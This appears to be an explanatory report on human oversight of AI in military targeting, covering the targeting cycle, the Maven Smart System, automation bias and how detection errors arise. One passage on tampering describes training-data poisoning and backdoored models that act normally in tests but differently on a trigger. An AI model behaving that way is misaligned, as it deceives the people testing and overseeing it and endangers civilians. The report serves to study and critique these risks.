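# Human Oversight of AI Outputs That Lead to Military Strikes

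## What lies between an AI output and a strike?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search sensor data for objects, propose which of them to attack, suggest weapons and, in some cases, steer a weapon to its target. Human oversight means that people check the software's outputs and can stop the actions that would follow. They do this within the targeting cycle, which runs from finding a possible target, through approval and attack, to assessing the result.

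For more than a decade, diplomats have mostly discussed weapons that attack on their own, and they turned to software that advises people more recently. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) traces this interest to reports that Israel used such software in Gaza and that Russia and Ukraine used it in their war. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* cites media reports that the Maven Smart System, a US targeting platform, was key to the fast, sustained targeting in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran.

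### One truck, six steps

Each military draws the targeting cycle slightly differently. The US Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), a manual on joint targeting, has six phases, which run from the commander's objectives to the assessment of results. Within the phase in which force is used, it sets out six steps for targets that need a quick decision: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. An AI output is easiest to trace through these six steps.

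In a hypothetical case, a surveillance drone is filming a road behind the enemy's front line when a truck with long tubes under a tarpaulin pulls up beside a farm building. The tubes could be artillery rockets or irrigation pipe.

In the *find* step, an object-detection model trained on labelled pictures of vehicles processes video frames. It draws a box around the truck and labels it "rocket launcher", with a score of 0.87. The score reflects how well the image fits what the model learned about that class, not the probability that the truck is a lawful target. An intelligence analyst then decides what to do about the object. Under the US manual, the options include pursuing it now, passing it to a slower planning process, looking for longer, or discarding it. The analyst can also have it entered on the no-strike list, a register of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces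 may not attack. Here the analyst pursues it, and the only physical result is that the drone makes another pass.

*Fix* means determining what the object is and where it is. More sensors turn towards the farm. The data now include, for example, a radar image and an intercepted radio signal. Software matches these with the video by place and time and produces one record with coordinates and an identity. An analyst must confirm that identity from the target's observed characteristics.

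The next step is *track*. A program moves the box from frame to frame and outputs the truck's position and speed, while a sensor operator watches and the camera follows. If the truck disappears under trees and the track breaks, the truck that comes out may be a different one. Under the manual, the staff are then expected to repeat the fix step, and perhaps the find step too.

People make most of their decisions in the step that the manual calls *target*. They use the record so far, maps, the no-strike list and the status of nearby aircraft. Software can output a ranked set of weapons and a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm a strike would do to civilians and civilian objects. Staff officers, supported by legal specialists, check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may shoot). A commander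 with the authority to do so then approves or refuses the strike. The manual states that a casualty number alone should not determine the decision. Approval produces an order, which is issued before any action is taken against the truck.

In *engage*, the order and coordinates reach an aircrew or an artillery battery. Software outputs a firing solution or, on a guided weapon, steering commands. A crew member releases the weapon and it hits the truck. Because this is the first result that nobody can undo, the manual has people keep identifying the target during the engagement, so that somebody can notice if a family walks out of the farmhouse.

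The last step is *assess*. Software compares images from before and after the strike and outputs "destroyed". An analyst uses that output to make a battle damage assessment, the judgment of what the weapon hit and with what effect. If the assessment confirms a miss, a commander may authorise a second attack. Even after a hit, the target's identity can remain uncertain. Burnt metal on a road shows that the weapon hit the truck, but it may not show whether the tubes were rockets. If nobody checks, "rocket launcher destroyed" goes into the record based on the model's first label.

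That label deserves the most attention in this sequence because it started as a guess about pixels, and each later person received it as part of a fuller and more official record. According to the manual, an aircraft with both sensors and weapons may complete all six steps from a single platform, with a much shorter approval process.

### Planned targets and targets of opportunity

The truck turned up during operations. The US manual calls such cases targets of opportunity and puts them under dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting deals with planned targets, which staff prepare beforehand. Staff may spend days preparing a target such as a bridge or a headquarters, or the target may sit for years in a database that supports a war plan.

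A planned target starts as a nomination, a proposal to treat a particular object or person as a target. Analysts open an electronic folder on it and add intelligence, legal notes and exact aimpoints. In some cases, intelligence agencies then vet the target by checking that the information behind the nomination is accurate and current. A board then validates the target by checking it against the commander's guidance and the law, and places it on a target list. The commander later approves a ranked list of the targets to attack in a given period.

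The US Department of Defense made vetting optional in the 2018 manual. The commander requests it for targets that have a high risk of mischaracterisation or that may have both civilian and military uses, and the agencies' answers do not bind the commander. The stated reason for not vetting every target is that doing so would overload the agencies and take resources from the risky cases. This reasoning is sensible when staff nominate targets by hand, but it becomes harder to defend when software can nominate targets faster than any agency can check them.

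The two routes tend to fail in different ways. The manual applies the same general standards of diligence to both, but accepts that a target of opportunity may get a less detailed workup. Errors with these targets tend to come from haste, though a sensor is at least observing the target at the time. More people have reviewed a planned target, but the information they reviewed may be out of date. For example, a headquarters can become a clinic after its target folder is compiled. The manual addresses this by having intelligence staff raise their concerns again if considerable time has passed since validation, but this depends on someone noticing how old the validation is.

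### Software that advises and weapons that choose

Nearly all the software in the truck example was for decision support. A decision-support system analyses data and gives people detections, nominations or courses of action, but does not itself apply force. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a person. The drone would have been an autonomous weapon if it had carried a warhead and a crew had launched it to dive on anything in a ten-kilometre square that its model labelled a rocket launcher. Autonomous weapons need not use AI, and some people count landmines among them.

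The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision support matters most when the output is wrong. A false positive is a detection or nomination of something that is not a valid target. In an autonomous weapon, as Blanchard and Bruun explain, a false positive leads directly to an attack unless something interrupts it. With decision support, harm requires a person to believe the output and act on it, which adds a safeguard. But decision support can influence many more decisions, including target lists, weapon choice, damage estimates and the assessment afterwards, while autonomous weapons work only in the execution phase. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the common view that such tools merely assist. Drawing on reported Israeli use since October 2023, they argue that the software is increasingly involved in identifying,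 selecting and nominating targets, and that this can displace people from legally significant decisions.

A system with a human *in the loop* needs a person to approve each engagement, while a system with a human *on the loop* proceeds unless a supervising person stops it. If a distracted operator fails to respond, the first system does not attack, but the second does. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), still classifies the supervised weapons as autonomous.

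The same weapon can have an operator in the loop or on the loop, because the category can depend as much on procedure as on engineering. The US Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires on its own. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts a person in the loop.

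Decision support can also be hard to distinguish from an autonomous weapon. An officer might receive eighty nominations in a shift and press "approve" on all eighty. On paper this is decision support with a human in the loop, but Blanchard and Bruun describe such a system as a de facto autonomous weapon because the operator's oversight is nominal. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) had made much the same point to delegates at UN weapons talks, arguing that a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's indication, without clear awareness, does not exercise human control in any substantive sense.

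A conscientious officer can end up there too, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. Good software makes this bias worse. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that when a system is usually right, it is rational to attend to other tasks, and that a long run without bad consequences can turn this into learned carelessness. Military conditions add to the problem, and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) names mental load, time pressure and high stakes as amplifiers. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) describes the mental shortcut involved with an example close to the invented one, in which an observer sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck and can come to believe they are loading rifles.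 Such a mistake is easier to make when the screen already shows the word "launcher".

Sharkey ranks human control in five levels, from most to least. At the first, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, a program lists targets and a person chooses from them. At the third, a program selects a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, a person has only a limited time to veto the attack, and at the fifth, nobody is involved. Sharkey accepts the first level, accepts the second if the person really deliberates, and rejects the other three. Rejecting the third level outright seems too strict, because what the person knows and can do matters more than the level. An officer who approves a single nomination after an hour with separate imagery is in a better position than one who picks from a list of fifty in a minute.

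### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, places three duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks:

- Distinction: they must tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and direct attacks only at the former.
- Proportionality: they must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
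- Precautions: they must do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians.

For the truck, distinction depends on whether the tubes are rockets, and proportionality depends on who is in the farmhouse and how much one launcher matters. Under precautions, the staff should consider whether ten more minutes of video would settle either point. Blanchard and Bruun add that people remain responsible for these judgments whether they use an autonomous weapon or a decision-support system. The user of an autonomous weapon makes the judgments before activation, and they have to remain true until impact, whereas the user of a decision-support system makes them with the output on the screen. How far that user may rely on the output is an open question.

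### Four conditions for real oversight

There is no agreed list of what a human overseer needs. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) lists adequate awareness, room to decide and the ability to intervene. Sterz and colleagues require power over the outcome, sufficient knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The last two matter, since an exhausted analyst may fail even with enough power and knowledge, but both are hard to observe from outside. Later sections test particular systems and incidents against four more practical conditions, drawn from these and similar lists: information independent of the machine, time, competence, and authority to refuse. These conditions leave traces in procedures, staffing and logs.

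Requiring independent information is stricter than requiring awareness. An officer may be aware of four screens showing the truck, but if every screen draws on the same detection, the officer has one piece of evidence. Independent evidence would be raw video, a separate sensor, or a source on the ground. Sterz and colleagues discuss the related measure of showing people the system's output only after they have formed their own view, so that the output cannot anchor them. Militaries buy this software because analysts cannot read all the data, and a person who redoes the work loses the time it saved. That is a strong reason not to recheck every detection, but a much weaker reason not to recheck the small share that somebody proposes to bomb.

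How much time a review needs depends on the case. In *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account published by Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, and the AI Now Institute, a research group, an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence that a man belongs to the enemy army. The analyst does not speak the dialect of an intercepted message, cannot reach the translator, skips the remaining evidence and confirms the software's score. The story is advocacy and is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how a lack of time can keep an analyst from getting independent information. An incoming missile can impose a deadline, but so can a commander who wants more strikes per day. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an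 excuse.

A competent overseer has to know the subject, in this case what a rocket launcher looks like from above and what farmers carry in that season. The overseer also has to know the software, including which objects the model confuses and in what light. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) calls for both domain knowledge and training in the pitfalls of the overseer's own role. Practice on deliberate mistakes seems to help. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had seen a system's errors in training became better at spotting them later.

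Authority to refuse means that a "no" stops the strike, or at least holds it until someone senior has looked. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that make no difference, such as a stop button that does not work. Refusal can also be allowed on paper but too burdensome to use. If an officer has to file a report after each rejection and none after an approval, some officers will approve outputs they doubt. The authority also has to last beyond approval. Sharkey includes a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack among the necessary conditions. For the truck, this means that somebody watching the farmhouse door can still reach the crew.

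## How does a targeting platform turn AI outputs into orders?

Until a few years ago, US staff officers moved a target such as the truck through eight or nine separate computer systems before anyone could fire at it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave that count in March 2026 while demonstrating the Maven Smart System, the software that replaced those systems. The count is approximate; *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon's figure was "six, eight, ten". Maven puts most of the targeting cycle on one screen, so it is a good place to see where people still act and what information they have when they do.

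### From drone video to a program of record

Project Maven began in 2017 because American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded more video than analysts could watch, and the Pentagon wanted computer vision to review it first. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a US data-software company, became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the project, which also produces target-recognition models, from the Maven Smart System, the platform on which people see the models' detections.

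Soldiers shaped much of the platform. From 2020 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force, tested it in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, and developers revised the software in 90-day cycles. The first test did not go especially well, CSET reports, but by 2022 the corps had made the platform central to its targeting. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that a five-year contract then extended it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or field. By May 2025 it had more than 20,000 users. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 for 2026, but it extrapolated this figure from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

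On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in a memo that Maven would become a program of record, a formally approved acquisition program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. The memo also gave Stanley's office 30 days to take over management of the platform. For the 2027 fiscal year the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion battle-management platform. Funding on that scale will probably make Maven's division of work between software and people standard across the US forces.

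### From a yellow box to a nomination

Suppose the truck with the tubes appears in Maven. An analyst sees a map and chooses which layers of data to show. At Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, those layers drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown a great deal. The sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents. The analyst can miss an error in the visible layers if the layer that would correct it is turned off. Last month's imagery, for example, might show the same truck unloading pipe at the same farm.

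Computer-vision models search the video and satellite feeds, and when a model detects an object that fits a class it has learned, a labeled yellow box appears around it. The analyst then confirms or rejects the label. CSIS describes this check as quick and straightforward and concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without a loss of analytical rigor, but it gives no error rates to support that conclusion. The analyst also sees the box before forming any view of the object. Sterz and colleagues discuss the opposite order, in which people form their own view before seeing the AI's output, as a guard against anchoring.

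Next, somebody has to turn the detection into a nomination. In the March demonstration quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, Stanley did this with "left click, right click, left click". According to the essay *Kill Chain* by the technology historian Kevin Baker, the detection goes onto a board much like those office teams use to manage projects. The board has a column for each stage of the targeting process, and the detection moves across them from left to right.

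After those three clicks, colleagues who open the board see a target at a certain stage of preparation rather than a box on a video frame. They can probably go back to the video, but whether they do depends on how much time they have and whether anything in the entry gives them a reason to look.

### From a nomination to an order

Once the truck is on the board, a user asks how to attack it. Maven's recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft, drones or artillery units, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then picks one. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Stanley said the proposed courses of action also cover the direction of attack and the munitions.

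The criteria in the public demonstrations concern how conveniently a force can hit the target, not whether it should. Every option in the ranked list is a strike, so a user who has begun to doubt the target's label has to do something other than pick from the list to act on that doubt. Maven may well also show the no-strike list and a collateral damage estimate at this stage, since CSIS writes that the platform brings the location of civilian populations into the same interface. If so, the order in which the user sees this information matters a good deal.

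The next step is approval, which sources describe differently. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven, says a request to strike goes up the chain of command for approval. CSIS describes a user who selects a weapon and can then order the strike. Baker's essay offers a way to reconcile these accounts. It says the system either sends the target to an officer for approval or moves it straight to execution, depending on who is using it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Both arrangements satisfy that promise, but a second person reviews the target only when it goes to an officer for approval. Otherwise, the person who chose the weapon makes the final decision.

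Probasco adds that Maven restricts data and changes the interface according to a user's role and clearance. There are good security reasons for this, but the officer who approves a strike and the analyst who nominated the target may be looking at different screens. A statement that the commander saw the evidence could therefore mean that the commander saw a summary but not the video.

Once a person has approved the strike, Maven automatically sends the target data and the fire order to an artillery unit. According to CSET, it uses a direct link to the system the Army and Marine Corps use to control their artillery, so nobody has to retype the coordinates.

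Retyping was slow, and a mistyped digit could put a shell on the wrong building, so few officers will want it back. But each person who carried a detection between Stanley's eight or nine systems also had a chance to ask what it was. A force that removes those handovers loses these checks unless it deliberately adds one to replace them. The single interface also risks common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. If the analyst, the weapons planner and the commander all work from one fused record, a wrong entry in it misleads all of them.

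Strikes by aircraft are less automated than this. CSET describes a 72-hour joint air tasking cycle that matches targets with weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers. In recent practice, staffs have coordinated much of the target list in spreadsheets and slides.

After the strike, the user watches the result through the same sensor feeds, and analysts examine the damage and store their assessments in Maven. Klare writes that the system can also review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. The system then bases its next nominations on these assessments, so any mistakes in them carry over.

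Other armed forces have comparable software. CSET groups Ukraine's Delta with Maven as a system that gathers intelligence from many kinds of sources to support decisions, usually about targeting, but notes that the national systems differ substantially. Some NATO allies use Maven itself, and alliance members joined a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. The role-based limits on data made that possible, but they also mean that an allied officer may have to judge a target using only the evidence that US release rules allow.

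### What the language models add

The steps so far can run without a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. After the object detectors find the truck, a language model can work on the records about it. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery and maps for the US military, told Manson that these models help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop possible courses of action. They can also take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. An analyst could ask in plain English whether similar trucks have visited the farm this month, get a summary, and then ask for a draft plan.

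Palantir's documents, which CSIS reviewed, list several such tools. One works on documents that users upload, another gives users assistants with access to the organisation's data, and a third lets people without programming skills build functions on top of a language model. A fourth helps staff apply the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. The public evidence for plan-drafting is thinner and comes largely from Batir's description and a 2023 Palantir demonstration, which used an invented scenario to show features the company was still planning.

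These functions change what a reviewer can check. An analyst can compare a yellow box with the pixels inside it in a second or two. To check the sentence "launchers have used this farm on six nights", the analyst has to examine each of the six records and then consider the nights the summary left out. The sentence is far easier to use than the records, so many people will probably use it without checking it.

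Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, was the first model in this role. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and Claude was still powering Maven's language functions during the Iran campaign of 2026.

Reports conflict on whether Claude generated targets there. Klare writes that commanders could use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other models and does not directly recommend targets. Scientific American also describes Claude's role as summarising information. A Washington Post report, summarised by McNamee, attributes target prioritisation to Maven as a whole, with Claude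 embedded in it, which is consistent with both accounts.

It is fairly clear that Maven could nominate targets without Claude, because its data fusion and damage assessment are older than any large language model. Claude's role in ranking targets is less clear, because Klare gives no source for that passage and Defense One relies on a single journalist. Some of the disagreement may be about wording. If an officer types "radar sites near the coast, most important first" and a language model fetches and sorts the records, one writer could call the model an interface while another could say it generated a target list.

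The sorting matters under either description. Officers with a long list and little time start at the top, so whatever sets the order influences what a force attacks first, even when a person approves every strike. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, denied in October 2026 that AI picks the targets. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, which is not hostile to the software, compares Maven to a food-delivery app that recommends sites it expects the user to want. Both can be right, because officers can make the final choice and still seldom pick a target the software did not recommend.

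### Which models Maven uses now

Maven no longer runs on Claude. After a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Anthropic's products. In mid-March 2026 Stanley said it would take more than a month to begin moving operations in Iran to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). That same week a Marine colonel told Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, that the Marines' version would not use Claude. Two users of "Maven" that spring could therefore have been using quite different software.

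*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". Michael named two replacements that Maven users had tried, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. A month later, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026), Sankar listed the replacements across the Pentagon as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and models with downloadable weights such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The people who build an application choose its model. The switch affected only language models, not the separate object detectors that draw the yellow boxes.

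Sankar said that the replacement had no operational impact, and Michael said that users liked ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster. Neither remark is about accuracy. Scientific American points out that every AI model fails in its own ways. To check outputs competently, a person therefore needs to know how that particular model fails. An analyst who has learned over a year where Claude's summaries tend to go wrong has to start again with Grok. If the next application on the same screen uses a third model, the analyst may not know which mistakes to look for.

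### What the speed figures count

The most quoted claim about Maven comes from Probasco, who writes that the XVIII Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise.

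Probasco does not define "performance" there, but reports elsewhere in the study that the corps' commander judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. The two headcounts also may not cover the same jobs. The 20 are the people in the cell and exclude the engineers at 21 or more companies whose software did much of the sorting, while the 2,000 seem to include everyone who supported the 2003 cell. The exercises ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets, where no civilians were present. The comparison is good evidence that a small staff can process targets quickly, but it includes no count of false positives and no test of whether the 20 people would have caught one.

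The corps has also given a narrower figure, which mostly measures how quickly data moves. General John Cogbill said in 2024 that the corps could complete a "target pass" in under a minute, C4ISRNet reports. In a conference speech that August, reported by MeriTalk, he said that the exercises began with AI identifying potential targets and the system passing them digitally to a unit that could fire.

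Army leaders also hope that firing units will one day make a thousand good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention, leaving no time for a second opinion. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* says that Maven can already make a thousand nominations an hour. That would not meet the Army's goal, because people would still have to decide on each nomination.

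CSIS writes that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what had been possible before the platform existed. This does not show that staff found, checked and approved 1,000 targets in a day, because planners usually prepare the opening strikes of a campaign in advance. If the air tasking cycle still takes 72 hours, many of the first day's targets must have been in the plan before the day began. The pace later fell. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

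These totals count every target the United States struck, including any it should not have struck. The White House said that every target was a legitimate military one, but The New York Times and others reported damage to civilian facilities, and one of the first day's targets was a school in Minab. The productivity figures don't show how many nominations people rejected or how many of the accepted ones turned out to be wrong, and an outsider would need both numbers to judge whether the speed led to more mistakes.

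Sankar, whose company sells the software, said in October 2026 that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took fifty people two weeks, and that with AI one person can do it in four hours. That works out to a little over 14 seconds per strike, which is enough time to accept a suggested match of aircraft and bomb but far too little to open a target folder and read it. If anyone checked the 1,000 targets, other people must have done so beforehand, and the four hours do not include their work.

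## Where do errors enter before a person sees a recommendation?

Before anyone sees the truck at the farm as a proposed target, its record has gone through a database, a sensor, a trained model, a program that merges reports, and another that ranks them. Each stage can add an error, and later stages rarely correct it.

### Old records and wrong labels

Some errors exist before any sensor points at the truck. Targeting software compares new detections with stored records about places, and each record describes a place as it was when somebody last updated it. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International showing that the school in Minab lay inside a naval compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. A record last updated in 2012 could therefore still wrongly show the site as part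 of the compound in 2026.

Training data can be wrong too. One object detector may need 10,000 labelled pictures, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. If the labellers mistook a few hundred pipe trucks for launchers, the model will tend to repeat the mistake on objects of that shape. This misleads staff about a whole class of objects, not just one place as a stale record does.

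Sometimes the pictures needed to train a model don't exist. When the Maven team tried to build one for hunting submarines, they found that the Navy wiped the hard drives on its P-8 patrol planes after every mission. The Navy resisted at first, but the team later got the recordings.

### Sensors and unfamiliar ground

A sensor records only part of what is there. From several kilometres away, the tubes under the tarpaulin may cover a few dozen pixels. Two sensors can also give different readings for the same object. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that a radar measures at 45 mph and a video tracker at 38 mph, because the two have different delays and viewing angles. Software that does not account for these differences may show one vehicle as two.

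People also miss things, and the software sometimes does better on the same footage. In one case from Manson's book, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. When the team later ran the video through Maven, the software detected him in less than a second. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) describes a live raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. A force that gave up the software would still make detection errors, including failing to notice some civilians.

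The software does worst in conditions unlike those in its training data. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. If it were trained on Houston, it would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The paper adds that operators can see the drop in performance in some cases but not all.

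Maven repeatedly misidentified objects. In Afghanistan in 2018, it labeled trees as people and rocks as buildings. Models that later reached 70% success there fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the models made mistakes when there was snow and when Russian tanks had their turrets blown off.

In Ukraine, the remedy was to retrain the models on more data. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how American staff collected new satellite images, including pictures of the long Russian column heading for Kyiv, and had contractors retrain the models overnight. This improved the models. But nobody can have spent long testing a model retrained overnight, and pictures of that column mostly train it to recognize tanks on a road in late winter.

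### What Maven's accuracy figures measure

The public figures for Maven's accuracy look inconsistent. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives about 80% for people, vehicles and buildings a week after combat trials began in late 2017. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven's detections in that early period were wrong more than half the time. In tests that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts of the XVIII Airborne Corps. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* says that accuracy can fall below 30% in desert such as western Iraq, where weather can abruptly change the landscape. Maven's training data emphasised deserts, so training on a type of terrain may not prevent errors after a storm has altered it.

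These figures are historical, and none covers the models US forces used over Iran in 2026, which have very probably improved. In March 2026, Manson said the public still lacked concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it is not.

*Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a search of an area ten kilometres by ten would produce about a thousand incorrect detections.

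"Accuracy" can mean the share of real launchers a detector finds, the share of its alerts that are right, or the share of all objects it classifies correctly. A detector can do well on one measure and badly on another, which might explain how early Maven could be 80% accurate in one account and mostly wrong in the other.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose that a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are valid targets. It finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 objects. An analyst then receives 585 alerts, 90 correct and 495 false, so about 15% of the alerts are correct.

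In general, if *p* is the share of objects that are targets, *s* the share of targets that the detector finds and *f* the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, then the share of alerts that are right is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The value of *p*, called the base rate, is a property of the place rather than the detector. It can change the result more than any software improvement.

| Valid targets among the objects | Other objects wrongly flagged | Alerts that are right |
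| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 5% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 5% | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 48% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 90% |

The detector finds 90% of the targets in every row. In the first row, half the objects are targets, as they might be in a test set that engineers have balanced for convenience. An official who saw only that test would expect 95 of every 100 alerts to be correct, but in the field only 15 would be. The detector still classifies 95% of objects correctly in the field because it correctly ignores many sheds and tractors, but software that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly.

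Forces seldom search at random, and if intelligence already places a rocket battery in the valley, the base rate there is far higher than the example's 1 in 100. Some US planners reason similarly about the Pacific. Manson has heard the argument that once civilian ships have had time to leave an area of sea, nearly everything still there is hostile, so a crude detector is good enough. That argument depends on the civilian ships having left. But automated detection is attractive largely because it can search places where nobody has a particular reason to look, and base rates are lowest there.

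Civilian police have had high error rates with a simpler task. In Roseville, California, AI-powered cameras flagged vehicles as stolen or used in a felony 1,427 times, and 71% of the alerts were wrong, according to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026). Part of the reason may be that few passing cars are stolen, so even a small rate of misreads can produce more false alerts than correct ones, though an out-of-date list of stolen cars could have the same effect.

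### Scores, decoys and tampering

The model labeled the truck a launcher with a score of 0.87. An analyst can read that score as a probability if the model is calibrated, meaning that 87% of the objects it scores at 0.87 are launchers. A model calibrated on a test set with as many launchers as other objects loses that calibration in a real landscape, where launchers are rare, because a much larger share of the objects with the same score are false alarms.

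Confidence scores also become less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods of estimating how sure a model should be, using images, text and advertising data. With every method, the estimates became less reliable as the data moved away from the training data. In the first snow of winter, the scores may drop too little to warn an analyst, or not drop at all.

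An enemy can cause errors on purpose by placing decoys where a wrong detection would do the most harm, whereas bad weather degrades detection wherever it occurs. Decoys also undermine test results, because engineers measured the error rate when no enemy was trying to raise it.

Tampering can also happen earlier. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes adversaries who corrupt training data or feed a system false sensor readings. It also describes models altered to behave normally in tests but differently when a particular trigger appears. Some research suggests that such hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including deliberate attempts to provoke it. The memo's evidence for these failures comes from experiments, and the memo argues only that they could plausibly affect military systems.

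### Fusion and ranking

A second source is the usual protection against a bad detection, and the base-rate example shows how much it can help. Before any alert, the odds that an object is a target are 1 to 99. An alert is 18 times as likely for a target as for another object (90% against 5%), so it raises the odds to 18 to 99, the 15% given above. If a second sensor with the same error rates also flags the object, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the odds rise to 324 to 99, or about 77%.

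Now suppose that the second report only repeats the first. A drone crew reports a launcher, a brigade includes that report in its evening summary, and the fusion software takes in both. The correct probability is still 15%, but software that treats the reports as independent will show 77%. A third copy would raise the figure the analyst sees to 98%, even though all three reports rest on one sighting of a tarpaulin.

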